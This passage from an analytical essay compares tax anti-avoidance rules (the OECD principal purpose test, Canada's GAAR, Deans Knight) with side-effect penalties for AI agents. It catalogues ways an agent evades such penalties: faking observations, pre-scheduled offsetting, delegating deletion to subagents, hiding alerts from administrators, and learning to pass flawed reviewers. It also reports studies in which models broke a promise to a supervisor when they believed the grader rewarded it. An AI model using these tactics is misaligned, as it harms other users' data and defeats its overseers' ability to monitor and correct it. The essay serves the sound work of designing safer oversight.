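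Tax treaties use the strictest wording. A treaty typically lowers the tax that one country charges on dividends or interest paid to residents of the other, so companies from third countries try to route their income through a treaty country. In 2017 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, added a principal purpose test to its model treaty. The test denies a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude, from all the facts, that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of the arrangement, which means a tax authority does not have to prove anyone's actual intent.

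The test has an exception for benefits that fit the object and purpose of the treaty. In one of the OECD's examples, a company wants to build a factory abroad and finds three countries equally suitable. It chooses the only one that has a treaty with its home country, and it keeps the benefit because treaties exist partly to encourage such investment. In another example, a company with no treaty protection is about to receive dividends and assigns them to a bank in a treaty country. The benefit is lost unless there are facts to the contrary.

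### Turner's intent verification

In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner proposed a purpose test for AUP called "intent verification". He reasoned that an agent working on a task should take only actions that make the task more attainable than doing nothing would. Any other action probably serves to lower the penalty.

One version, which we can call the attainability test, assumes that the designer divides the agent's behaviour into very small steps. If *h* is the history so far and *Q*ₜₐₛₖ is how well the agent could do its task from then on, a step *a* passes only if

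$$Q_{\text{task}}(h, a) > Q_{\text{task}}(h, \varnothing)$$

A step that fails the test receives a penalty of 1.01, while the entire task is worth at most 1. The agent would always do better by doing nothing than by taking such a step, so this penalty deters much more strongly than an added penalty of 20%.

The other version is for larger actions, such as going to the store and buying food, which could conceal a step that only lowers the penalty. Under this pure-task test, the agent may either do what it would do if there were no penalty or do nothing. Turner described it as following the best plan for the task until that plan has too much impact. He also suggested that a designer might allow nearly optimal plans.

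Intent verification was meant to stop several tactics that Turner and others had noticed:

- **Faking observations.** The agent builds a device that detects which auxiliary goal it is pursuing and shows it whatever that goal rewards. Its measured ability then stays constant while it changes the world freely. On the server, the device could be a program that displays a false list of intact backups.
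- **Offsetting in advance.** The agent sets events in motion that will reduce a later penalty.
- **Delaying the impact.** The agent pushes the damage past the end of the measuring period.
- **Hiding or suppressing human reactions.** The agent conceals its plan, or keeps people from responding to it, so that their responses do not add to the measured impact.

An agent can get around Turner's proof that no later action can reduce an AUP penalty by offsetting in advance. Suppose again that an archive holds a copy of the backups. The agent first schedules a nightly job that restores any missing backup. Scheduling the job incurs no penalty, because no backup is missing yet. When the agent then deletes the backups, the no-op forecast includes that night's restoration, so the penalty is only 1 unit, for the hours without backups. The agent receives 10 for freeing space and scores 9, even though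 the restored backups fill the disk again by morning. It would score −5 if it deleted the backups and restored them itself.

The attainability test catches this plan because scheduling the job does not help free space, and it catches the false list for the same reason. Turner expected that, if the steps are small enough, every one of these tactics includes at least one step that does not help the task, but he did not prove this.

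The expectation seems too optimistic when a single action both advances the task and lowers the penalty. Moving the backups to a scratch disk that the server later wipes passes the test because the move itself frees the space. Switching off an alert about missing backups would normally fail, but it passes if an administrator who saw the alert would stop the agent, because concealing the loss then makes the task more attainable.

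The test also penalizes sensible precautions. Asking the other team whether it still needs a file, or copying the file before changing it, may contribute nothing to the agent's own task.

### Both tests on the company server

Suppose this is the agent's last chance to act, so the disk stays full if it does nothing. Its options are then as follows, with the value for the task including the cost of building a subagent:

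| Route | Value for the task alone | Attainability test | Pure-task test | Score with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups directly | 10 | Passes | Passes | 2 |
| Clear temporary files | 6 | Passes | Fails | 5 |
| Start a subagent that deletes the backups | 9 | Passes | Fails | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | Always allowed | Always allowed | 0 |

Starting the subagent passes the attainability test because it is worth 9 to the task, while doing nothing is worth 0. The agent therefore still delegates. Applying the test to smaller steps might help, since writing the code that makes the subagent stop on cue does not free any space. But if the agent starts a ready-made subagent with a single command, there is no separate step to test.

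The pure-task test rules out delegation, because without a penalty the agent would delete the backups itself, scoring 10 instead of 9. But the test also rules out the careful route of clearing temporary files, which the agent prefers only because of the penalty. That leaves deleting the backups or doing nothing. At a penalty weight of 1 the agent deletes them, and above 1.25 it does nothing.

Turner's suggestion of allowing nearly optimal plans does not solve this. The careful route is worth 4 less than the best plan and delegation is worth only 1 less, so any margin wide enough to allow the careful route also allows delegation.

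The pure-task test doesn't flag delegation at all when delegating is the more efficient way to work. Suppose the agent is busy and would need 2 units of its time to delete the backups itself. Direct deletion is then worth 8 to the task, and delegation is still worth 9. An agent with no penalty would delegate, so delegation passes the test, and it scores 9 because the maker's measured impact is 0. Agents built on language models often have a real task reason to delegate, since a subagent can work in parallel.

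In this version of the example, the legal thresholds disagree about delegation, and all three would reject the careful route that the designer wants. Delegating instead of deleting the backups directly gains the agent 1 on the task and avoids a penalty of 8, so a sole-purpose test would allow it but a main-purpose test would not. Taking the careful route instead of deleting directly loses 2 on the task and lowers the penalty by 7, so its only purpose is to lower the penalty. The agent is responding to the penalty as the designer intended, much as people who claim the clean-energy credits that concerned Judge Eid respond to the incentive exactly as Congress hoped.

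A purpose test for agents therefore needs something like the exception in the principal purpose test. The careful route fits the object of the penalty because the other team keeps its data, while delegation lowers the penalty without reducing the harm to the team. To apply the exception, the designer must know something about real impact, which a purpose test was supposed to make unnecessary. But the designer may need less precision than before, since they only have to compare two routes and see whether the lower penalty came with less damage.

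### Objections to intent verification

One critic asked how the test could distinguish an agent that honestly keeps its impact low from one that releases a subagent and maximizes its goal. Turner replied that building the subagent would take many steps that do not advance the task. For larger actions, he said, using a subagent would be less effective than pursuing the goal directly, so the pure-task test would exclude it. This reply assumes that delegating is less efficient than acting directly.

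The critic then argued that any plan short of the best one for the task can be roughly split into parts that help the task and parts that hurt it. For an agent that makes coffee, taking care not to crush a baby hurts the task. If the steps are small enough, a genuinely low-impact plan would therefore fail the test just as one that evades the penalty does. Turner answered that a step can be worse than the best available and still better than nothing. Making one paperclip is better than making none, and an agent that crushes a baby might be switched off. The critic replied that, in that case, avoiding the baby is the best plan for the task.

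The critic also imagined a machine that asks how many paperclips the agent wants. The agent enters one, and the machine asks it to confirm that it doesn't want more. Confirming is a bad move for an agent that values paperclips, but it is what a low-impact agent should do. Turner accepted that the test might be too strict and left open how far it could be relaxed.

Another reader pointed out that the attainability test can penalize every action until the last possible moment. This happens if the agent knows exactly how its world works and can do the task just as well later, because no step it takes now makes the task more attainable than waiting would. Turner agreed, but did not expect the situation to be common. It could easily arise on a quiet server with a distant deadline, where clearing temporary files today would fail the test because the agent could equally well begin tomorrow.

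### Measuring purpose in a trained model

Turner's tests need a value for *Q*ₜₐₛₖ, but an agent built on a language model usually has no such number to inspect. Its written reasoning is the closest equivalent to Liberty Global's internal documents, but it is incomplete evidence. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of an OpenAI model on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. The models mentioned their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, in 30–32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

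The researchers wanted to measure reward-seeking, meaning how far a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Observing ordinary behaviour does not help much, because a good grader rewards what developers want anyway. They therefore changed the model's beliefs and observed whether its behaviour changed too:

1. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a fictional world. In this world the grader rewards one habit, and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
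2. The researchers trained one copy of the tested model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and recorded how often each showed the habit.

Let *R*(*G*₊, *D*₋) be how often the habit appears when the grader *G* favours it and the other authority *D* opposes it. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(G_{+}, D_{-}) - \operatorname{logit} R(G_{-}, D_{+})$$

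where logit *R* is the logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*), which keeps the measure sensitive when a habit is very rare or very common. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The documents always set the two authorities against each other because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that everyone shares it. Simply stating the preferences in a prompt would not work well either, since models sometimes recognized such prompts as a test.

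Most of the habits were harmless style choices, such as using single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

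The next experiment tested four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed only at capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Their choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed little.

A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. It broke the promise at these rates:

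| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2, so the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader would reward honesty. The method also detected models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. For one coding habit, the grader's average influence on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the influence rose only from 2 to 15 points.

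A designer could adapt this method to a side-effect penalty by using two copies of the agent. One copy would learn that the penalty does not count damage by subagents but that the designers object to such damage. The other would learn that the penalty counts this damage but that the designers do not mind it. If the first copy delegates harmful work much more often, it is delegating because of the penalty. An agent that delegates only to save time would do so about equally often under either set of beliefs.

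This would show an agent's general tendency, whereas a court decides the purpose of a particular transaction. A designer could use the result to decide whether to deploy the agent, but not to set the penalty for one deletion. The evidence so far comes mostly from short programming tasks, and the rise during training was observed in a single run. Højmark and colleagues also warn that more capable models may notice a planted belief and hide how they would otherwise act.

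## General anti-avoidance rules and who applies them

A purpose test used alone would reject the careful route on the company server, because the agent clears temporary files only to lower its penalty. A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) also tests whether the saving defeats the purpose of the provisions that produced it. Elliffe argues in *Legal Perspectives on the Enactment and Interpretation of General Anti-Avoidance Tax Laws* that GAARs around the world share this test, along with one for how contrived the arrangement is. Elliffe gives an example from Germany, where owners can deduct the interest on a loan for a home they rent out, but not for one they live in. Two families each buy a flat in the same new building and rent it to the other. Both can then deduct their interest, although each lives in a flat identical to the one it bought.

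To tax these families, a GAAR has to override provisions that they have followed exactly. Somebody must decide when that is justified.

### Three questions in Canadian law

Canada added a GAAR in 1988 as section 245 of the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985). In its current form, the section raises three questions:

1. Did a transaction, or a series that includes it, produce a tax benefit, such as a lower or later tax bill?
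2. Was obtaining this benefit one of the main purposes of the transaction?
3. Does the result misuse particular provisions, or abuse the provisions read as a whole?

If the answer to each question is yes, the authorities recalculate the tax in whatever way is reasonable to deny the benefit. They can refuse a deduction, allocate income to someone else or treat a payment as a different kind.

A designer could ask the same questions about an agent's plans. On the server, the natural comparison is with deleting the backups directly, which has an impact of 8:

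| Plan | Lower penalty than direct deletion? | Is that one of the main purposes? | Does the other team lose its data? | Impact charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups directly | No | No | Yes | 8 |
| Clear temporary files | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Start a subagent that deletes the backups | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Empty the backup files but keep their names | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Compress the backups without loss | Yes | Yes | No | As measured |

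At a weight of 1, delegation now scores 1 and emptying the files scores 2, while the careful route keeps its score of 5. The rule also covers a busy agent that would delegate even without a penalty, because avoiding a penalty of 8 is still one of its main purposes in delegating.

The third question looks easy here only because the table is based on the assumption that the penalty exists to protect other people's data. Courts have to work out a provision's purpose from its text and history, and they often disagree.

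### Deans Knight

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) concerned Forbes Medi-Tech, a drug research company that by 2007 had about $90 million of unused losses and other tax credits but too little income to use them. Canadian companies can carry such losses forward for 20 years. Section 111(5) removes this right when someone acquires control of the company, unless the company continues the same or a similar business. Courts had read "control" to mean owning enough shares to elect most of the board.

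In 2008 Forbes made an agreement with Matco, a venture capital firm, that kept Matco just short of this:

1. Forbes moved its assets and liabilities into a new parent company, Newco, and kept the tax losses.
2. Matco bought a debenture, a form of loan, that it could convert into some of Forbes's voting shares and all its non-voting shares.
3. Newco remained the majority shareholder on paper, but Newco and Forbes needed Matco's consent for many activities outside the agreement. In return, Newco had a guaranteed minimum payment for its remaining shares, even if no chance to sell them came up.
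4. Matco found a fund manager that used Forbes to raise money from the public and invest it in high-yield debt.

Forbes, now called Deans Knight, claimed nearly $65 million of the old losses and credits for 2009 to 2012. The Tax Court found a tax benefit and an avoidance purpose but no abuse. The Federal Court of Appeal disagreed, and the Supreme Court sided with the tax authority by seven votes to one.

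Justice Rowe, for the majority, distinguished a provision's rationale from the means Parliament chose to carry it out. Parliament chose the share-control test as a means because it gives a clear answer for most transactions, which have nothing to do with tax. The rationale was to stop unrelated buyers from using a company's losses to offset the income of a different business. Matco had gained the functional equivalent of control, and the company's only remaining link to its past was its tax losses. Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023) announced that it would forfeit about $21.6 million it had prepaid in 2014.

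The distinction between means and rationale also applies to a penalty. Counting missing files is a means, which a designer might choose because a computer can do it quickly. The rationale is that other teams should still be able to use their data. An agent that empties the files without deleting them avoids the penalty but defeats its rationale, much as Matco did with the share-control test.

Justice Côté reasoned in dissent that if Parliament drafts a specific rule carefully and leaves a highly foreseeable gap, the gap is probably intentional, and using it is not abuse. An agent could make the same argument about delegation, since Armstrong published the subagent problem in 2020 and any designer who still uses the original AUP formula could have read about it. The argument seems weaker for penalties than for statutes, because a designer may leave a known gap open for lack of a fix.

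### How broadly to state the purpose

Aird & Berlis' *Federal Court of Appeal Applies GAAR to CCPC Planning* describes a 2026 case in which two courts used the same legislative history and reached opposite results. Before selling shares at a gain, DAC Investment Holdings moved its legal registration from Ontario to the British Virgin Islands, while remaining a Canadian resident for tax. It therefore no longer counted as a Canadian-controlled private corporation. Such corporations pay extra tax on investment income so that people cannot defer tax by holding investments through a company.

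The Tax Court thought that Parliament had deliberately created separate regimes and that DAC had simply moved from one to the other. The Federal Court of Appeal held that the Tax Court had stated the provisions' purpose too generally. In its view, they aimed to prevent deferral, and the move changed only the company's tax.

Geoffrey Loomer, a law professor writing in the Canadian Tax Foundation's *Perspectives on Tax Law & Policy* (2022), traces such disputes to premises missing from the statute. He doubts that better wording in the GAAR would help much, because a judge cannot give more weight to a purpose that the provisions do not reveal. He wants Parliament to state the principle behind each important set of rules, with worked examples in the official notes.

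The Government of Canada's *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, a 2022 consultation paper, considered adding such statements. It warned that general statements might be hard to apply to particular facts, while detailed ones would take much work for uncertain benefits.

A designer has much less to explain than Parliament does. The designer could state in one sentence that other people should still be able to do what they could before, except where the task requires otherwise. That rule settles the case of the emptied backups but leaves unclear whether the agent may fill disk space that another team was hoping to use next week, so the designer would need to add examples as such cases arise.

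### The 2024 amendments

Canada's general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) originally did not apply to any transaction whose primary purpose was genuine and unrelated to the tax benefit. According to the Government of Canada, this test was the reason in about 29% of the cases since 2005 in which courts found the GAAR did not apply. In a case about the retailer Loblaw, the judge thought the company had misused the Income Tax Act, but its main purpose was to make money from investments abroad, so the GAAR could not apply.

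Canadian Pacific borrowed in Australian dollars to get a tax advantage. The court held that this was not an avoidance transaction because the loan's main purpose was to raise capital. If the company had borrowed in another currency and switched later, the switch would have been a separate transaction with an obvious tax purpose. An agent that starts a ready-made subagent with a single command creates the same difficulty, because there is no separate step whose purpose can be judged.

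The government considered treating every choice within a transaction as a separate transaction, but worried that this would burden ordinary business decisions. Parliament instead lowered the purpose threshold to "one of the main purposes" from January 2024.

The amendments also make a serious lack of economic substance an important sign of abuse, though not proof. The Act's examples closely match the ways of escaping a side-effect penalty. They include offsetting financial positions, the timing between steps, circular flows of money and the use of an accommodation party (someone who takes part to help the scheme work). The Act generally considers the taxpayer's gains and risks together with those of related parties, as an attribution rule does.

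Another sign is that the taxpayer expected the tax benefit to exceed the non-tax return. The consultation paper had suggested a much looser test, which required the benefit to exceed ten times the profit. Delegation gains the busy agent 1 in task reward and avoids a penalty of 8, so the enacted test flags it but the ten-to-one test would not. The enacted test also flags the careful route, which saves 7 in penalty and loses task reward, so a designer should not treat this test as decisive either.

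### Britain's double reasonableness test

Britain enacted a narrower rule in 2013, the general anti-abuse rule. It applies only to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax provisions, which lawyers call the double reasonableness test. A judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must still ask whether somebody else could reasonably defend it. In *Deans Knight*, the Tax Court and Justice Côté saw no abuse, which would have been a strong argument for the company under the British test.

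The British tax authority must also consult an independent advisory panel before it applies the rule. A court must take the panel's opinion into account but does not have to follow it.

A designer could approximate the British test by blocking a plan only if every reviewer on a panel condemns it. Suppose each of three reviewers condemns an abusive plan 90% of the time and an innocent plan 10% of the time, and their errors are independent:

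| Rule for blocking a plan | Abusive plans blocked | Innocent plans blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 10% |
| Two of three must condemn it | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three must condemn it | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring unanimity protects honest work but misses more than a quarter of the abuse. That may be acceptable for a tax system, where taxpayers have rights against the state, but it is a poor choice for reviewing an agent that can keep proposing new plans. Three copies of one language model would also share many errors, so a panel of them would improve on a single reviewer much less than the table suggests.

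### Rules, standards and the rule of law

The economic case for broad standards depends largely on how often a situation arises. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that a detailed rule takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work to apply, because somebody has to decide what it requires in each case. Suppose a rule takes 100 hours to write and half an hour to apply, and a standard takes two hours to apply. The rule saves time only after about 67 cases. On a server, this favours fixed rules for routine deletions and a standard for unusual plans.

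Weisbach's argument that advisers seek out the unusual cases formal rules get wrong is another reason to keep a standard in reserve. In *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines* (2002), he added that making a tax harder to avoid can let a government raise the same revenue with less economic waste.

Loutinsky, in *Gladwellian Taxation*, notes that unclear boundaries are harder to plan around, and that a general anti-avoidance rule can cover a new scheme before the legislature has written a specific rule against it. But the uncertainty falls hardest on honest taxpayers, because a business with an ordinary reason for a transaction may not know whether the rule will deny its tax savings, while people selling a tax shelter know what they are doing.

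Prebble and Prebble argue that general anti-avoidance rules breach the rule of law, which requires that people be able to tell in advance what the law permits. Statutory definitions help little. Lord Denning, an English judge, held that a scheme is avoidance if one can tell that someone carried it out in that particular way to avoid tax. Prebble and Prebble consider this test circular. They also ask whether the special problems of income tax justify the breach.

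Part of the objection concerns liberty and dignity, and those concerns do not obviously apply to a program that deletes files. The need for guidance does. Suppose the agent believes there is a chance *x* that a reviewer will mistake the careful route for abuse and charge 8 units instead of 1. With a penalty weight of *β*, its expected score is

$$6 - \beta(1 + 7x)$$

At a weight of 1, the agent still prefers the careful route to doing nothing unless *x* is above 5/7. At a weight of 4, it does nothing once *x* exceeds 1/14, or about 7%. A heavy penalty combined with an unpredictable reviewer can therefore stop useful work, even if either would be tolerable alone.

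### Disclosure, advance rulings and penalties

Tax authorities can apply a GAAR only to schemes they notice, so Canada requires taxpayers and their advisers to report certain transactions. One warning sign is confidential protection, which the Government of Canada defines as anything that prohibits disclosing the details or structure of a scheme. An agent's plan deserves similar attention if it stops the designer from seeing how the plan works.

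Since 2024, a taxpayer who loses under the GAAR also owes a penalty of 25% of the extra tax. The penalty does not apply if the taxpayer reported the transaction, or reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about an identical or almost identical transaction. On the $21.6 million in *Deans Knight*, which predates the change, the penalty would have been about $5.4 million.

A waiver of this kind gives a self-interested agent surprisingly little reason to report itself. Let *d* be the chance that somebody notices an unreported plan, *q* the chance that a reviewer then calls it abusive, and *s* the surcharge. At a weight of 1, the expected scores for delegation are

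$$\text{Unreported: } 9 - 8dq(1+s) \qquad \text{Reported: } 9 - 8q$$

Reporting a plan is better for the agent only if *d*(1 + *s*) is greater than 1, where *d* is the share of unreported plans that somebody notices and *s* is the surcharge as a fraction of the normal penalty. With a 25% surcharge, somebody would have to notice more than 80% of unreported plans. If they noticed 40%, the surcharge would have to exceed 150%. The designer can avoid relying on the agent to report by having the server record every process and file change in a log that the agent cannot edit.

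Taxpayers can also request an advance ruling, in which a tax authority states how it will treat a planned transaction. The ruling generally binds the authority if the taxpayer described the facts accurately. At a weight of 4, an agent that estimates a 5% chance of a mistaken charge expects 0.6 from the careful route. With a favourable ruling it would expect 2, so it should accept a delay that lowers its payoff by up to 1.4. The designer could let the agent reuse a ruling for identical tasks, but allowing reuse for "almost identical" tasks would give it a new boundary to exploit.

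### Evidence from companies and courts

Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The general anti-avoidance rule*, studied how corporate tax avoidance changes when a country enacts or strengthens a GAAR. They used a stacked difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in affected firms with the change in unaffected firms around each reform and then combines the comparisons. Avoidance fell significantly, and the fall appeared among both domestic and multinational firms. It was largest among firms that had previously avoided the most tax and among firms in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. However, governments may strengthen enforcement in other ways at the same time, and this design cannot easily separate the effect of the GAAR from the effects of those changes.

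The same problem is more serious in China, which introduced its GAAR on January 1, 2008. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, followed 517 Chinese firms from 2006 to 2010 and found less avoidance after the rule took effect. They attribute the reduction to stringent new legislation and the consolidation of China's tax law, so the GAAR may explain only part of it.

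Measured avoidance can also fall while firms keep looking for savings. For example, the multinational groups that Gschossmann and Pfrang studied moved staff to low-tax subsidiaries that could then qualify for an exemption.

Canadian officials considered using the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) in about 1,600 audits between 1988 and March 2021 and applied it in roughly 80% of them. In about half of those, it was only a fallback argument. Over the last six years of that period, they assessed $4.1 billion in tax using the rule, though the government expected to collect less. The government regards the GAAR as reasonably effective and thinks it deters many schemes that auditors never see. But it acknowledges that the rule has not ended the cycle of specific rules and new schemes to get around them, which was one of its original aims.

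Few of these disputes end in a judgment. Goodmans' *Is Sham A Successful Argument For The Crown* (2025) identified 82 decided cases since 1988 that raised the GAAR. It also examined 27 cases in which the government argued sham, meaning the documents misrepresented the parties' real legal rights. The sham argument succeeded in 44% of cases when the government made it without the GAAR and in 18% when it raised both, perhaps because officials add arguments when their case is weak. Vern Krishna's *GAAR and The Westminster Principle* describes the tax agency's success with the GAAR as mixed. Win rates are hard to interpret because taxpayers and officials settle or drop the disputes they expect to lose.

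### A human reviewer

The simplest counterpart to a judge is a person who looks at the agent's plan and asks whether its low penalty reflects less damage. This person can use ordinary knowledge that the formula lacks, such as what backups are for. The main constraint is time, because an agent can delete the backups in seconds. Canada's 1,600 audits amount to only about one a week, and officials have to present each proposed use of the GAAR to a committee from three government bodies. The *Deans Knight* dispute ended 15 years after the 2008 agreement.

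Slow review works for taxes because taxpayers expect to pay eventually, with interest. Deans Knight prepaid its bill partly to limit that interest. An agent may discount a later penalty heavily, or never receive it if training or deployment has ended. Suppose a reviewer discovers the delegation 200 steps later and imposes a penalty of 8 units plus 25%, or 10 in total. With a discount factor of 0.99, that penalty lowers the agent's discounted return by only 10 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 1.3. Delegation therefore still scores about 7.7, well above the careful route.

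The designer could increase the penalty the longer it is delayed, but this helps only while the agent still has future reward to lose. Withholding the task reward until the review ends is more reliable. Neither method restores deleted data, so the review has to come before any irreversible step.

People cannot approve every plan, however. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, observes that ChatGPT's agent currently asks its user before taking consequential actions, and argues that this will become impractical if such assistants are to be truly useful. The three Canadian questions suggest a way to choose which plans a person reviews. A program can calculate the benefit of every plan by comparing its penalty with that of the most direct route, and send a person only the plans with large gaps. It would miss a plan if the measure understated the direct route's impact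 as well as the plan's.

Canadian courts place the burden of proving abuse on the tax authority and give the taxpayer the benefit of the doubt. A designer could do the opposite and hold a doubtful plan until the agent has shown that the other team can restore its data. Cowx and Kerr's results give this some support, though they concern firms that expect to face a court.

### A language model as reviewer

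A language model can check plans nearly as fast as an agent produces them. The designer would give the model the penalty's purpose, some examples and the full plan, and ask whether the plan lowers the penalty without lowering the harm. Blair-Stanek and colleagues' tests on tax strategies showed that a model that can invent a scheme may still be bad at judging one, though current models are much more capable than the ones they tested.

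The larger problem is that the agent may learn from the verdicts. Taxpayers and their advisers also study judgments, but they have only a few dozen GAAR decisions to learn from. An agent in training can receive millions. If a reviewer wrongly passes a fraction *e* of abusive plans, and the agent tries *n* plans whose outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1-e)^n$$

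If the error rate is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one error is 63% after 1,000 plans and more than 99% after 5,000. Training then reinforces any plan that got through by mistake. Højmark and colleagues observed reward-seeking grow during training, which is consistent with this.

A designer can reduce this pressure by using the reviewer only to block plans and keeping its verdicts out of the reward. But a designer who keeps adjusting the agent until the reviewer stops blocking its plans is still training against the reviewer, only more slowly. A second reviewer not used during development would give a less biased estimate of how much abuse remains.

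The reviewer also needs facts that don't come from the agent. Loutinsky warns that judges learn what a GAAR means partly from the arguments of lawyers, some of whom earn their living from tax shelters. A reviewing model that reads only the agent's description of its plan similarly relies on an interested party. It should instead see the server's logs and the result of a trial restoration.

### An agent that follows the purpose itself

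Loutinsky concludes that an effective response has to target the avoidance mentality, not just individual tax shelters. For an agent, this would mean training it to care about the reason for the penalty, so that it does not look for ways around the formula.

Boeglin proposes law as teaching material for this kind of training. Earlier writers mostly treated law as an umpire that calls foul when an AI system misbehaves, and Boeglin thinks it can also serve as a coach. Statutes and judgments contain centuries of answers to the question of how one party should carry out another's wishes, in a form that models can learn from. Boeglin divides the problem into four parts:

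- *Control* means keeping the agent on its task while leaving it enough freedom to do the task well.
- *Orientation* means settling whose objectives it should serve.
- *Divination* means working out what those people want from what they say and do.
- *Ethics* means knowing which instructions and methods to refuse.

In Boeglin's example, a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a night when the Indianapolis 500 has pushed the price to $1,000. The user may be going to the race, or may prefer a cheaper room of the same quality in nearby Indianapolis. Legal methods of interpretation would help the agent weigh the instruction against the user's past bookings and normal commercial practice. The law would also bar the agent from hacking the hotel's booking system to get a discount.

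An agent on the server could read its penalty in the same way and conclude that the designer wants the other team to keep its data. Boeglin acknowledges likely objections, including that law is flawed, incomplete and written for humans. Tax law poses a particular difficulty because it allows people to keep their taxes low, as Hand accepted in *Gregory*. A model that learned its attitude to penalties from tax cases might learn to do as much as the rules allow to reduce them. Designers would want it to learn how judges find a rule's purpose without adopting the taxpayer's point of view.

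How a designer teaches the purpose seems to matter. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model on cases resembling a particular test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misconduct on a test of fictional dilemmas. Documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well.

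For a side-effect penalty, this favours explaining to the agent why other people's options matter over training it to avoid a list of forbidden tricks. The evidence is indirect, because these experiments did not involve an agent that earned more reward by getting around a penalty. Continued training on a flawed penalty formula might gradually undo what the agent had learned about the penalty's purpose.

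Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (September 2026) gives models the simpler instruction to fail a task rather than work around a rule. If the server had no temporary files to clear, an agent following this instruction would leave the disk full and report that it could not finish. It would score 0 instead of the 9 it could get by delegating. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

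The instruction still requires the agent to recognize a workaround. An agent may start a subagent to save time or to hide damage, and the command can be identical in both cases. To follow the penalty's purpose, the agent would have to consider what happens to the backups, and stop to request a ruling if it could not tell whether anyone still needed them.

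## What side-effect penalties have achieved in experiments

The experiments described so far, including those with vases, sushi and off-switches, mostly used gridworlds with a few dozen states. Researchers have since tried penalties in much larger simulations and on agents built on language models. These tests provide evidence about evasion only if the agent had a way to evade the penalty and the researchers measured the damage separately from the penalty.

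### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Simple patterns can develop in complicated ways. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and creates or destroys nearby cells. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a goal area and 1 point for each red cell it removes. It earns nothing for green patterns, many of which are so fragile that a careless agent destroys them. Some boards also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

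The penalty used the starting-state baseline. The agent lost a fixed amount whenever a cell changed from its starting value, and got the same amount back if it reset the cell. For the final score, Wainwright and Eckersley instead compared the board with what it would have become without the agent. They tested each agent on 100 fixed levels, ten times per level.

On boards without spawners, the penalty worked moderately well. In the pattern-building task, a weight of 1 cut damage to green patterns from 35% to 21% of the possible maximum, while task performance fell from 48% to 42%. With spawners on the board, agents that had to remove red patterns did much worse:

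| Penalty weight | Task performance | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 91% |
| 1 | 29% | 10% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 1% | 11% |

About 10% in the last column is random variation. Every new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting state, so destroying it reduced the agent's penalty. At a penalty weight of 1.5, the agent did almost nothing. On levels where it only had to reach an exit, even a weight of 0.1 cut the completion rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

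The agent could not delegate, because SafeLife 1.0 has no tasks with several agents. But it learned to lower its penalty by undoing changes it had not caused, as the agent in the sushi restaurant did. Destroying yellow patterns in this way reduced the penalty, but the damage showed up in the separate score for those patterns.

### AUP in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The boards have billions of possible states, too many to calculate the agent's abilities in each one, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate them:

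1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress what it saw into a single number.
2. This number became the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how much of that reward the agent could collect after each action.
3. The agent trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, while the weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

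Nobody told the agent that green patterns mattered. Compared with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, it performed as follows:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy boards | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove patterns, easy boards | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
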